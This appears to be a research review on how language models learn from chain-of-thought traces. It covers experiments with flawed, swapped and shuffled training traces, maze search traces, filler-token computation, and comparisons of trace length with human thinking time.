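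A trace with a wrong final answer can still contain valid steps, so a student model's improvement after training on such traces doesn't show that valid reasoning is unimportant. In a small check for *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues read ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers, all from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of the ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of the flawed solutions, which counts the ways to choose four courses from a list, double-counts some combinations and misses others but still reaches the correct total of nine. Sorting traces by their final answers therefore gives two groups that both mix good and bad steps, and the groups may not be very different.

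Chandra and colleagues then had the Gemma model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions that reached the correct answer, in different proportions, and trained a 2-billion-parameter student on each mixture.

| Share of wholly flawed traces | Best score on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
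| 100% | 8 |

Before training, the student solved 12% of the problems without examples in its prompt, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse. Unfamiliar style can't explain the decline, because the student's initial loss was about the same for every mixture, so it predicted the flawed text about as well as the good text. This is cleaner evidence than the randomized digits that the content of the steps matters, although it comes from one small student and one test.

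The harm also depends on how much error the task tolerates. In Countdown, a model has to combine a few given numbers to reach an exact target. The same 2-billion-parameter student solved 36% of these puzzles after training on solutions with correct answers and 16% after training on solutions with wrong ones. On grade-school word problems, it did slightly better after training on solutions with wrong answers, solving 40% compared with 38% after training on correct ones.

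The kind of error in a trace may matter more than the number of errors. *Shape of Thought* cites a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that language models tolerate many isolated errors in their training data but are very sensitive to errors that corrupt all the later steps. This fits the Berkeley results. A randomized digit is an isolated error, and other examples can outweigh it. Shuffling the steps breaks the connection between each step and the one before, and if every trace is shuffled, the student has no good examples to learn that connection from.

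### Right answers with wrong explanations

In most of these experiments, nobody checked each step of the students' traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, made the steps checkable by writing the training traces with a fixed rule. Their students answered questions about a passage of text, and each trace had two steps, classifying the question and then picking out the relevant facts.

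One question is what position the French politician Gilbert Collard held while he was in the European Parliament, which he joined in 2019. The correct trace labels the time relation "during" and selects the fact that he was general secretary of the National Rally from 2018 to 2022. The incorrect trace labels it "equal" and selects the fact that he was a member of the Socialist Party until 1992. Both versions of the training data had the correct final answer.

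They trained two students, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three sets of questions. CoTemp has questions about overlapping events, like the one on Collard, MARCO has real search queries, and bAbI has simple comprehension puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Task | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
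| CoTemp | Llama | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MARCO | Qwen | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Bhambri and colleagues list as a main finding that incorrect traces outperformed correct ones, but this was true in three of the six comparisons, and correct traces did better in the other three. Correct traces clearly beat training on answers alone only once, for Qwen on MARCO, where answer-only training had almost completely failed. On CoTemp and bAbI, students trained on correct traces did slightly worse than students trained on answers alone. These students could find the answer in the passage without writing any steps. A trace that always points to the wrong facts is little help in predicting the right answer, so training probably pushes the student to rely on the passage instead.

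The study's headline figure of 28% makes more sense as the share of all test problems on which the trace and the answer were both correct than as the share of correct traces that led to a correct answer. In their summary of the 2026 version, Bhambri and colleagues write that correct traces led to correct answers "only 28% of the time," which suggests the second reading. The detailed results in the first version don't support that reading, because the share of correct traces followed by a correct answer ranged from about 5% on MARCO to 96% on bAbI.

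The two quantities can differ widely. On bAbI, the Llama student trained on correct traces got both the trace and the answer right on only 22.6% of the problems, although 94.5% of its correct traces led to correct answers. The first figure is low because the student picked the right facts for its trace only a quarter of the time. By calculation from the same results, its answers were also right about 94% of the time after an incorrect trace, so a correct trace made practically no difference to the answer on this task. This supports Bhambri and colleagues' main argument more strongly than the 28% does, at least for tasks that students can do without steps.

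They also tested whether the traces that are best for training are the easiest for people to follow. They trained students on R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and the rule-based traces. R1's raw traces produced the best students, but 100 participants recruited online rated them the least interpretable. R1's trace for the Collard question compares his party membership with his post as general secretary, and sets aside an entry listing him as an Anglican bishop as a possible data error. The rule-based trace is two sentences long. The ratings measure how readable a trace is, so they don't show whether R1 was reasoning. R1's traces also contain much more text, which may be why students learn more from them.

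### When damage matters

Wadhwa and colleagues' shuffled traces and Bhambri and colleagues' incorrect traces both came before the answer, but the shuffled traces did severe harm and the incorrect ones did fairly little. This is probably because Bhambri and colleagues' traces were short, fluent sentences in a fixed form. A student could easily learn to write one and then answer from the passage. A randomly shuffled trace has no order to learn, and a student that has to produce one first may never get to the answer.

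Experiments with web agents, models that carry out tasks on websites, also suggest that training on broken traces can be worse than training on none. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on full traces completed 41.5% of its tasks, and one trained without traces completed 33.6%. When the researchers cut off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters, the student completed 31.0%, and with a limit of 250 characters, 26.8%. They suggest that the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

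A lightly damaged trace can be invalid but still useful for training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tests this on grade-school mathematics, using traces that a program can check. The researchers shuffled 10% of the tokens in part of each training trace. A model trained on these traces was nearly as accurate as one trained on clean traces, even out of distribution, but none of the traces it wrote passed the check. A strict checker can reject a trace over one misplaced token, so this result doesn't mean that the model wrote nonsense. The researchers also caution that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

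The damage tests make it hard to believe that students learn a valid argument line by line, because they would then have picked up far more of the errors. In mathematics, the tests are equally strong evidence against the idea that students only copy a style, since the students trained on shuffled steps showed the most of that style but gained almost nothing from it.

But the students in all three main studies were pre-trained, and that earlier training may have let them correct the damage. A model trained on a great deal of correct arithmetic can probably learn from a solution containing "7 + 5 = 13" without learning to repeat the error. A model trained from scratch has no earlier training to draw on, so it is more surprising that some have learned to solve mazes from traces that belong to other mazes.

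## Models trained from scratch on steps that can be checked

A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so everything it learns comes from data the researchers chose. They can also generate traces with a fixed procedure and use a program to check every step the model writes. This lets them measure trace validity, which is whether every step is correct under the procedure's rules, without interpreting ordinary prose. The drawback is that the models are small and are trained on only one kind of puzzle.

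### Searching a maze

At Arizona State University, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Their traces recorded the work of A\*, a search algorithm from 1968. A\* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has dealt with. It gives each cell $n$ a score:

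$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's free neighbors to the open list. When it closes the goal, it traces the path back to the start.

Suppose the start is at (1,3), the goal is at (2,5), and the only free cells next to the start are (1,2) and (1,4). The trace would begin like this:

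```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close 1 3 c0 c3
create 1 2 c1 c4
create 1 4 c1 c2
close 1 4 c1 c2
```

The last two numbers on each line are $g$ and $h$. Cell (1,4) scores 3 and cell (1,2) scores 5, so the search continues from (1,4). In the study, traces often ran to thousands of tokens.

A program checks a model's trace by replaying it with its own open and closed lists. It rejects the whole trace if the model ever enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one it just closed, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or gives a path that doesn't match the search. It doesn't check whether the search was optimal, and it doesn't count closing a cell out of turn as an error. A valid trace is therefore a legal search, but A\* might have searched differently.

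### Traces from the wrong maze

The researchers trained one model on solutions alone, one on correct traces followed by solutions, and one on swapped traces. In the swapped data, every maze kept its correct path but came with the trace of a search through a different maze. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. They then trained two more models on mazes with randomly scattered walls, one with correct traces and one with swapped traces.

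The table shows the percentage of test mazes each model solved. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the caves come from a random walk that digs through solid wall.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
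| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On familiar Wilson mazes, models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and both did far better than models trained without traces. With the second training set, models trained on swapped traces did much better than those trained on correct ones, both on the familiar scattered walls and on caves, which were new to the models. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting parameters, the gap on caves was smaller but still large (87.8% compared with 66.3%). None of the traces produced by the models trained on swapped traces were valid.

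Part of that gap may come from how hard it is to write a correct trace. Across the five test sets, the checker couldn't parse 31% of the traces from the model trained on correct traces of scattered-wall mazes, compared with 4% from the model trained on swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues also saw many responses reach the 32,000-token limit without a solution. A model trained on correct traces has to keep an exact record of its search through the maze and may never answer if it loses track, while one trained on swapped traces can write any plausible search and then answer.

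The researchers also swapped only some of the traces, using a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. When they swapped all of them, accuracy was at least as high as with only correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude from this U-shaped curve that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. This makes sense if a model can learn either to rely on traces or to ignore them, since neither approach works reliably when only some traces are swapped.

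Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths improved accuracy but did not reliably improve the traces. The model trained on correct traces of scattered-wall mazes went from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on familiar mazes, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the Wilson model, that share stayed at about 98%. The swapped Wilson model reached 99.5% accuracy but still produced no valid traces.

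### Whether the correct traces mattered

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that the meaning of traces isn't why they help. If it were, the researchers say, every correct path should come with a valid trace. The Wilson model came close to this on familiar mazes, where 97.7% of its correct paths had valid traces. A model can't write thousands of tokens of legal search by luck, so this one had learned to produce a real search. The experiment doesn't show whether its answers depended on that search. They may have, even though a different model succeeded with irrelevant traces.

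The tests on longer problems are better evidence for the skeptical reading. The researchers trained a model on Wilson mazes whose correct traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, but 35.0% of those needing 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those needing 4,000 to 4,500. Across the same three ranges, the share of its correct paths that came with valid traces fell from 87.9% to 61.7% and then 51.8%.

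Longer traces offer more chances for error, but this explains only part of the decline. The model gave both a valid trace and a correct path on about 60% of the familiar lengths. If errors were equally likely at every token, that figure would be roughly 38% for the longest group, but it was 8%. The model had apparently learned a search that worked mainly at the lengths it had practiced. (The researchers didn't run this test with swapped traces, so it can't show which kind of training copes better with length.)

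Similarly, the model wrote longer traces for harder searches only when the mazes were of a familiar kind. On Wilson mazes, the rank correlation between the length of its traces and the length of the A\* traces was 0.98, but on scattered-wall mazes it was 0.02. In a related test, a model trained on Wilson mazes solved only five of 100 grids where the start and goal were in open space, often after writing far too much.

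### Computing with dots

The swapped traces contained nothing about the maze the model was solving, so they must have helped in some other way. They may have taught the model about grids in general, much as explanations placed after the answer helped Wadhwa and colleagues' student models. Or the model may have used the extra tokens to do more computation, regardless of their content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed, on a different puzzle, that a model can do this.

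In their 3SUM puzzle, the model has to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, the answer for the list 01, 10, 73, 27 is "true" because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, as do their second digits, and each 10 counts as 0.

A model with 34 million parameters was trained from scratch on examples, half of which wrote out the sums of all the pairs and half of which had dots in place of those sums. On lists of 12 three-digit items, the model scored 100% when it had only dots before the answer. A model trained to answer immediately scored 66%, close to chance, even with five times as many training steps. On lists of six items, the dots made no difference.

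Dots work because the model computes something at every position, whatever token is there. One dot's position can hold the sum of the first two items, the next can hold the sum of the first and third, and so on. The next layer can then search for a third item that completes each pair. To test this, Pfau and colleagues froze all of the trained model except its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the dots.

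Models don't easily learn to use dots. Trained on dots alone, they scored about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than without dots. They needed examples that split the puzzle into parts they could compute at the same time. Examples that worked through it in sequence, with later steps depending on earlier results, didn't help them use dots.

### What extra tokens can add

The theory of computation helps explain this limit. A transformer, the type of network used in nearly all language models, passes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all positions at once. Without intermediate tokens, transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Working out the order of five cups after a long series of shuffles is probably not in this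 class, because each shuffle acts on the result of the last.

Written steps get around the limit because the model can read back what it has written. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each token as a kind of memory that the model updates. The model gains little power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but it gains real power on sequential problems if the number grows in proportion to the length. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a transformer allowed any polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on its steps can imitate any computer program.

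Dots don't provide this kind of memory, because a dot is the same whatever the model has just computed. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer reading $n$ tokens corresponds to a circuit of constant depth with $\text{poly}(n)$ gates, where $\text{poly}(n)$ means some power of $n$. With a polynomial number of dots, the count becomes

$$\text{poly}(\text{poly}(n)) = \text{poly}(n)$$

and the depth stays constant, so the problem is still in TC⁰. Dots let the model do more things at once, but they don't let it carry out a longer sequence. If a model uses irrelevant traces in the same way, they should stop helping when a problem needs many steps in a row. The theory can't settle what happens on a 30-by-30 maze, though, because it concerns how difficulty grows with the input, and it describes what a network could compute rather than what training will teach it.

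### Swapped traces in school mathematics

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which shares some authors with the maze study, repeated the swapping experiment on problems with a controlled number of steps. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The model must find the number of organs in a marsh, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

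| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the swapped traces gave almost no benefit on the longer problems. Even on lengths seen in training, they were slightly worse than no traces. The model trained on them solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, presumably without steps, but only 30% of those with 11. Here the content of the traces clearly mattered. The scrambled traces never passed the checker, but they kept some of that content and worked much better than no traces on problems of 15 and 20 operations.

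Even the model trained on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid trace. This was true of 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. The checker is strict enough to reject a step that uses the wrong quantity even when its value is right. In the manatee problem, replacing the number of manatees with the number of salivary glands would invalidate the trace, although both are 21.

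Earlier work had claimed that such models plan, partly because their solutions had no unnecessary steps. The researchers also tested this claim by changing only which quantity the problem text asked for. On problems of 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with an unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and it reached nearly 10% in a version with more irrelevant facts. Most of the unnecessary steps were part of solving the original question. The researchers conclude that short solutions aren't good evidence of planning. However, over 90% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary step, even though the models had never been trained on such questions.

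### The "mirage" study

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), another Arizona State team, made a broader claim about generalization in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained models to apply two operations to short strings of letters. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and told to apply F1 and then F2, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer.

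The researchers changed the task, length and format of the test problems. In the main task test, models trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations and were then tested on the fourth. They scored 100% on familiar pairs and 0.01% on the new one, where they got the intermediate step right but almost always got the answer wrong. Models trained only on F1 followed by F2 were also tested on F2 followed by F1. All of their answers were right but all of their intermediate steps were wrong, because they still applied F1 first and both orders give the same result.

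Models trained on four-letter strings got no three- or five-letter strings right, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four. Changing the question's format by adding, deleting or replacing tokens steadily lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

Some of these tests were impossible to pass, even for a perfect reasoner. In the most extreme task test, models were trained on only one of the two operations and then had to apply the other, without any example of what it did. Tests with letters that never appeared in training have a similar problem. *To See the Unseen* (2026) found that a transformer's internal representations of unseen symbols become nearly identical during training, so the model can barely tell them apart.

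The tests on a new pair of operations and on new lengths are fairer, but the training data did little to make models learn a general rule. A model trained only on four-letter strings can get them all right by learning where each of the four letters goes. Adding about 15 examples of a new kind per 100,000 was enough for the models to adapt quickly.

The study also gives a mathematical bound on the average test error $R_{\text{test}}$:

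$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average training error, $B$ is the largest possible error on one example, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\Delta$ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound guarantees good performance when the distributions are close, but it doesn't predict failure when they are far apart. If a model is trained on four-letter strings and tested on five-letter ones, the distributions don't overlap and $\Delta = 1$. The bound is then at least $2B$, twice the largest possible error, so it holds for any model, including a perfect one.

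The blogger Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objected that the first version of the study used a model with about 600,000 parameters, too small to reveal much about reasoning models. He also argued that applying fixed operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing course. He added that people do badly outside their own fields too. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* revisited an example in which a Gemini model contradicted itself about whether 1776 was a leap year. The reporter found that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered correctly.

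The current version of the study includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and two pretrained models fine-tuned on the letter tasks. On the new pair of operations, the pretrained model with 8 billion parameters scored 8.5% and the one with 14 billion scored 0.01%. But after training on two-step problems, both also scored 0% on one-step problems, which should have been easier. These failures look more like the result of narrow fine-tuning that limited the models to one form of answer, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments, than a general inability to reason.

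Other small models have generalized much better. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained by reinforcement learning to follow a chain of links saw only examples that needed at most four steps, yet it solved every test problem, including ones that needed up to 11. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), by contrast, models trained without traces to find the deepest path in a structure scored 99.8% on familiar problems, 34.9% on new lengths and 0% on new structures. Adding traces almost always improved generalization. Small models often fail on longer problems, but not always, and the result depends heavily on the task and the training.

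### From small models to larger ones

The dots result partly carries over to large pretrained models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open models on questions that require adding two remembered facts. DeepSeek V3 improved from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots before the answer, and Kimi K2 improved from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens. The extra tokens helped only when they came after the question, which is what we would expect if the model uses them to work on the question. These gains are modest, and much smaller than those from the dots in Pfau and colleagues' puzzle.

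The result with swapped traces held less well when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their experiment with a pretrained Qwen model of 8 billion parameters. They used 50,000 Wilson mazes and traces in plain English. The table shows the percentage of mazes the model solved.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
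| Solutions only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They write that these preliminary results suggest their findings can generalize, because Qwen did much better after training on swapped traces than before. But training on solutions alone also greatly improved it, and beat swapped traces on four of the five types of maze. They acknowledge that Qwen may already have been trained on mazes in pre-training and needed only to learn the answer format. Swapped traces did worse than correct ones on every type, by more than 20 points on depth-first mazes. The most surprising finding from the small models, that an irrelevant trace is far better than none, did not recur in this larger one.

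## How trained students use their steps

Experiments with damaged training data test what a student learns from a trace, but not how the trained student uses the steps it writes. Researchers have studied trained students in two ways. Some compare a student's traces with its teacher's, or with how long people take to solve the same problems. Others change a step in a trace and check whether the answer changes, which directly tests whether the answer depends on that step.

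### Trace length and human thinking time

People usually take longer over harder problems, so psychologists treat reaction time as a measure of mental effort. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues reported that the length of a reasoning model's trace predicted how long people took, both across problems within a task and across different kinds of task.

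In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether distillation passes this pattern on to students. The first Chinese idiom in the title is about a person who fails to copy the way people walk in the city of Handan and forgets their own walk. The second is about a dye that is bluer than the plant it comes from, meaning a student who surpasses the teacher.

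They tested 14 models on six tasks for which human reaction times already existed. The models were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six R1 students, and six ordinary instruction-following models of the same sizes and families as the students. For each model and task, they calculated the correlation

$$r = \text{Corr}(\log C,\ \log T)$$

where $C$ is the number of tokens the model wrote on a problem and $T$ is the time people took. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its students and 0.53 for the ordinary models.

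Accuracy went the other way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six models in the middle two columns. (The paper prints R1's average as 97.2, but its six scores average 96.2.)

| Task | People | Ordinary models | R1 students | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 96.0 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic in words | 95.1 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 94.2 |
| Syllogisms | 84.6 | 83.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
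| Judging consistency | 83.9 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Relations (such as A > B > C) | 72.1 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 94.2 |
| Everyday causes | 81.6 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 88.9 |
| Average | 85.5 | 85.7 | 90.0 | 96.2 |

So the students solved more problems than the ordinary models, but their effort matched human effort less closely. Whether distillation made them better or worse at reasoning depends on whether the test is performance or likeness to humans.

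Hu, Peng and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation to what they call the Linear Inflation Law. They divided each model's average trace length by its accuracy, so a model averaging 500 tokens at 80% accuracy would score 625. The students' scores were about 2.44 times those of the ordinary models. The researchers conclude that students lengthen their output by a fixed factor, however hard the problem is.

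But a fixed factor can't explain the drop. If a student wrote exactly 2.44 times as much as the ordinary model on every problem, then

$$\text{Corr}(\log(2.44\,C),\ \log T) = \text{Corr}(\log 2.44 + \log C,\ \log T) = \text{Corr}(\log C,\ \log T)$$

because adding the same constant to every value leaves a correlation unchanged. The students would have kept the ordinary models' 0.53. Since they fell to 0.34, they must have lengthened some traces much more than others, and not the ones on which people spend longer.

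The test settings may partly explain this. Every model always chose its most probable next token, and DeepSeek had found that this makes models with long traces repeat themselves. A student that keeps repeating itself writes a very long trace even on an easy problem.

The students also failed to match R1 in this respect. They apparently learned how much R1 tends to write, but not which problems it writes more about. Their overall spread of trace lengths was close to R1's, but when the researchers compared lengths problem by problem within each task, the average correlation with R1 was only 0.32. The ordinary models averaged 0.39, though that difference could be chance.

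These correlations are tentative for several reasons. All six students learned from the same teacher and data, and the difference between teacher and students only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.044$). One task had only 20 problems, so a true correlation of 0.5 could easily come out anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. On arithmetic, nearly every model scored close to perfect, so trace length could vary a lot without affecting accuracy. Most of the ordinary models are not the exact versions that DeepSeek started from, so some of the gap between 0.53 and 0.34 may come from their instruction training.

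Hu, Peng and colleagues also conclude that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning and is lost in imitation. The evidence that it emerges from reinforcement learning is thin. The comparison used only R1 to represent reinforcement learning, and R1's correlation of 0.64 was not far above the 0.56 of DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model.

### Whether trace length measures effort

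All of this assumes that a long trace means a lot of effort, which Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They ran six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks on gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and varied how much it wrote, down to no trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens for adding one-digit numbers as for adding two-digit numbers, although people are slower with two digits.

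Reasoning models may write longer traces for harder problems because they have learned to associate certain kinds of questions with long traces. Developers train them on data in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations. The maze models trained from scratch may be an example, since the length of their traces correlated with difficulty only on the kind of maze they had trained on.

The test with shortened traces is weaker than it looks because many of the problems are easy for a model of that size, and shortening a trace can't do much harm if the model can solve the problem without writing anything. Trace length is also an odd measure of effort on those problems, since most of the tokens weren't needed.

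De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and follows established dimensions of problem difficulty. Hu, Peng and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by proposing that trace length reflects effort in models trained by reinforcement learning but not in models that learned by copying traces. Their proposal doesn't really answer Vankov and colleagues, who tested a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning.

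Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, varied the effort setting on two gpt-oss models and found that trace length matched human times about equally well at each setting. A higher setting evidently makes traces longer but barely changes which problems get the longest ones. De Varda's side can take this as a sign that the models respond to something stable about the problems, though Vankov's side can reply that a learned habit would be just as stable.

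Neither side needs to believe that the words in a trace are the thinking itself. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, where they did their research, de Varda and colleagues note that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and suspect that the real computation takes place in an internal form that isn't language. Their claim is about how much work a problem requires, so it could be true even if most of the sentences in the trace described that work poorly.

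### Where a student's sentences come from

Trace length is a crude way to compare a student with its teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines individual sentences to find out whether a student still behaves like its teacher on new problems or reverts to how it behaved before distillation.

They had each student solve problems from the 2024 AIME and GPQA Diamond, then split its responses into sentences. They fed every response to three models: the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the student itself. If a model gives the $K$ tokens of a sentence the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the sentence's probability is their geometric mean:

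$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\right)$$

A sentence of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6, their geometric mean. Averaging keeps long sentences from looking improbable just because they are long.

Liu, Yan and colleagues call a sentence shared if the teacher, the original student and the distilled student all give it nearly the same probability. Otherwise, they compare the teacher's probability with the original student's. If the teacher's is clearly higher, the sentence is a teacher sentence, and if the original student's is clearly higher, it is a student sentence. If the two are close but the distilled student's probability is different, usually higher, the sentence is boosted. For example, if the teacher and the original student both give a sentence 0.5 and the distilled student gives it 0.9, distillation has strengthened a tendency the original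 student already had.

Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average, so the students carried their teachers' behavior over to new problems rather than simply reverting to their earlier behavior. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of a response, where the student analyzes the question and plans. They were also more common in correct responses than in wrong ones.

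In a student trained on only 800 examples, boosted sentences were more common in the later parts of correct responses, but in the two students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they were more common in wrong responses. Distillation can apparently strengthen harmful patterns in a student's output as well as helpful ones.

Teacher sentences and right answers could be linked only because easy problems make both more likely. Liu, Yan and colleagues therefore changed how they chose training responses. When they had several responses to a question from the same teacher, they kept the one with the most teacher sentences. Students trained on these responses scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher, averaged over four mathematics tests, than students trained on randomly chosen ones. In one setting, students scored 56.2% with random choice and 58.7% with this method, but choosing the longest response gave 57.9%.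 Most of that gain may therefore come from having more text to learn from.

The method also can't separate reasoning from style. If a teacher often writes "wait" and the original student never did, every such "wait" counts as a teacher sentence. The label means only that the teacher was much more likely than the original student to write the sentence, and the student may still have been able to write it before training. Repeated sampling has the same difficulty when a base model solves a problem very rarely.

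### The shape of a solution

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, compared the structure of traces rather than their wording. In the Game of 24, for example, a player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 3, 11, 11 and 12, a model might start with 11 + 11 = 22, add 12 / 3 = 4 and get 26. It might then start over, calculate 3 − 11 / 11 = 2, and multiply by 12 to get 24.

ReJump turns this into a tree, with the untouched puzzle at the root and one branch for each attempt. It also records each move the model makes around the tree as a calculation, a check of earlier work, or a backtrack to try something else. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the traces and draws the trees. People who inspected its trees for MATH-500 problems judged about 80% of them correct.

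To compare two trees $T$ and $T'$, Zeng and colleagues count the nodes they would have to add or delete to turn one into the other, and divide by the size of the larger tree:

$$\text{tree similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(T,T')}{\max(|V|,|V'|)}$$

Here $|V|$ and $|V'|$ are the numbers of nodes. If the larger tree has ten nodes and the conversion takes three edits, the similarity is 0.7. For the moves, they compare how often each type follows another, such as a check after a calculation. The table shows how closely a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the R1 student built from it resembled R1.

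| | Qwen model | R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, trees | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| MATH-500, moves | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Game of 24, trees | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Game of 24, moves | 0.873 | 0.905 |

The student was closer to R1 on every measure. On MATH-500, though, it had mostly learned R1's pattern of calculating, checking and backtracking, and its way of breaking up a problem was hardly closer to R1's. This fits with what Hu, Peng and colleagues found about length, in that a student can learn its teacher's steps without learning when to use them.

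Students did not improve on one important measure, the share of attempted solutions within a trace that were correct. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models solved more Game of 24 puzzles than ordinary models mainly because they tried more solutions per trace. Trying more solutions helps if the model can recognize a correct one, and it is easy to check whether an expression equals 24. If each attempt had a 20% chance of being correct and the attempts were independent, five attempts would include a correct answer 67% of the time. A single long trace then works much like the repeated sampling that researchers use to measure coverage, except that the model checks its own answers.

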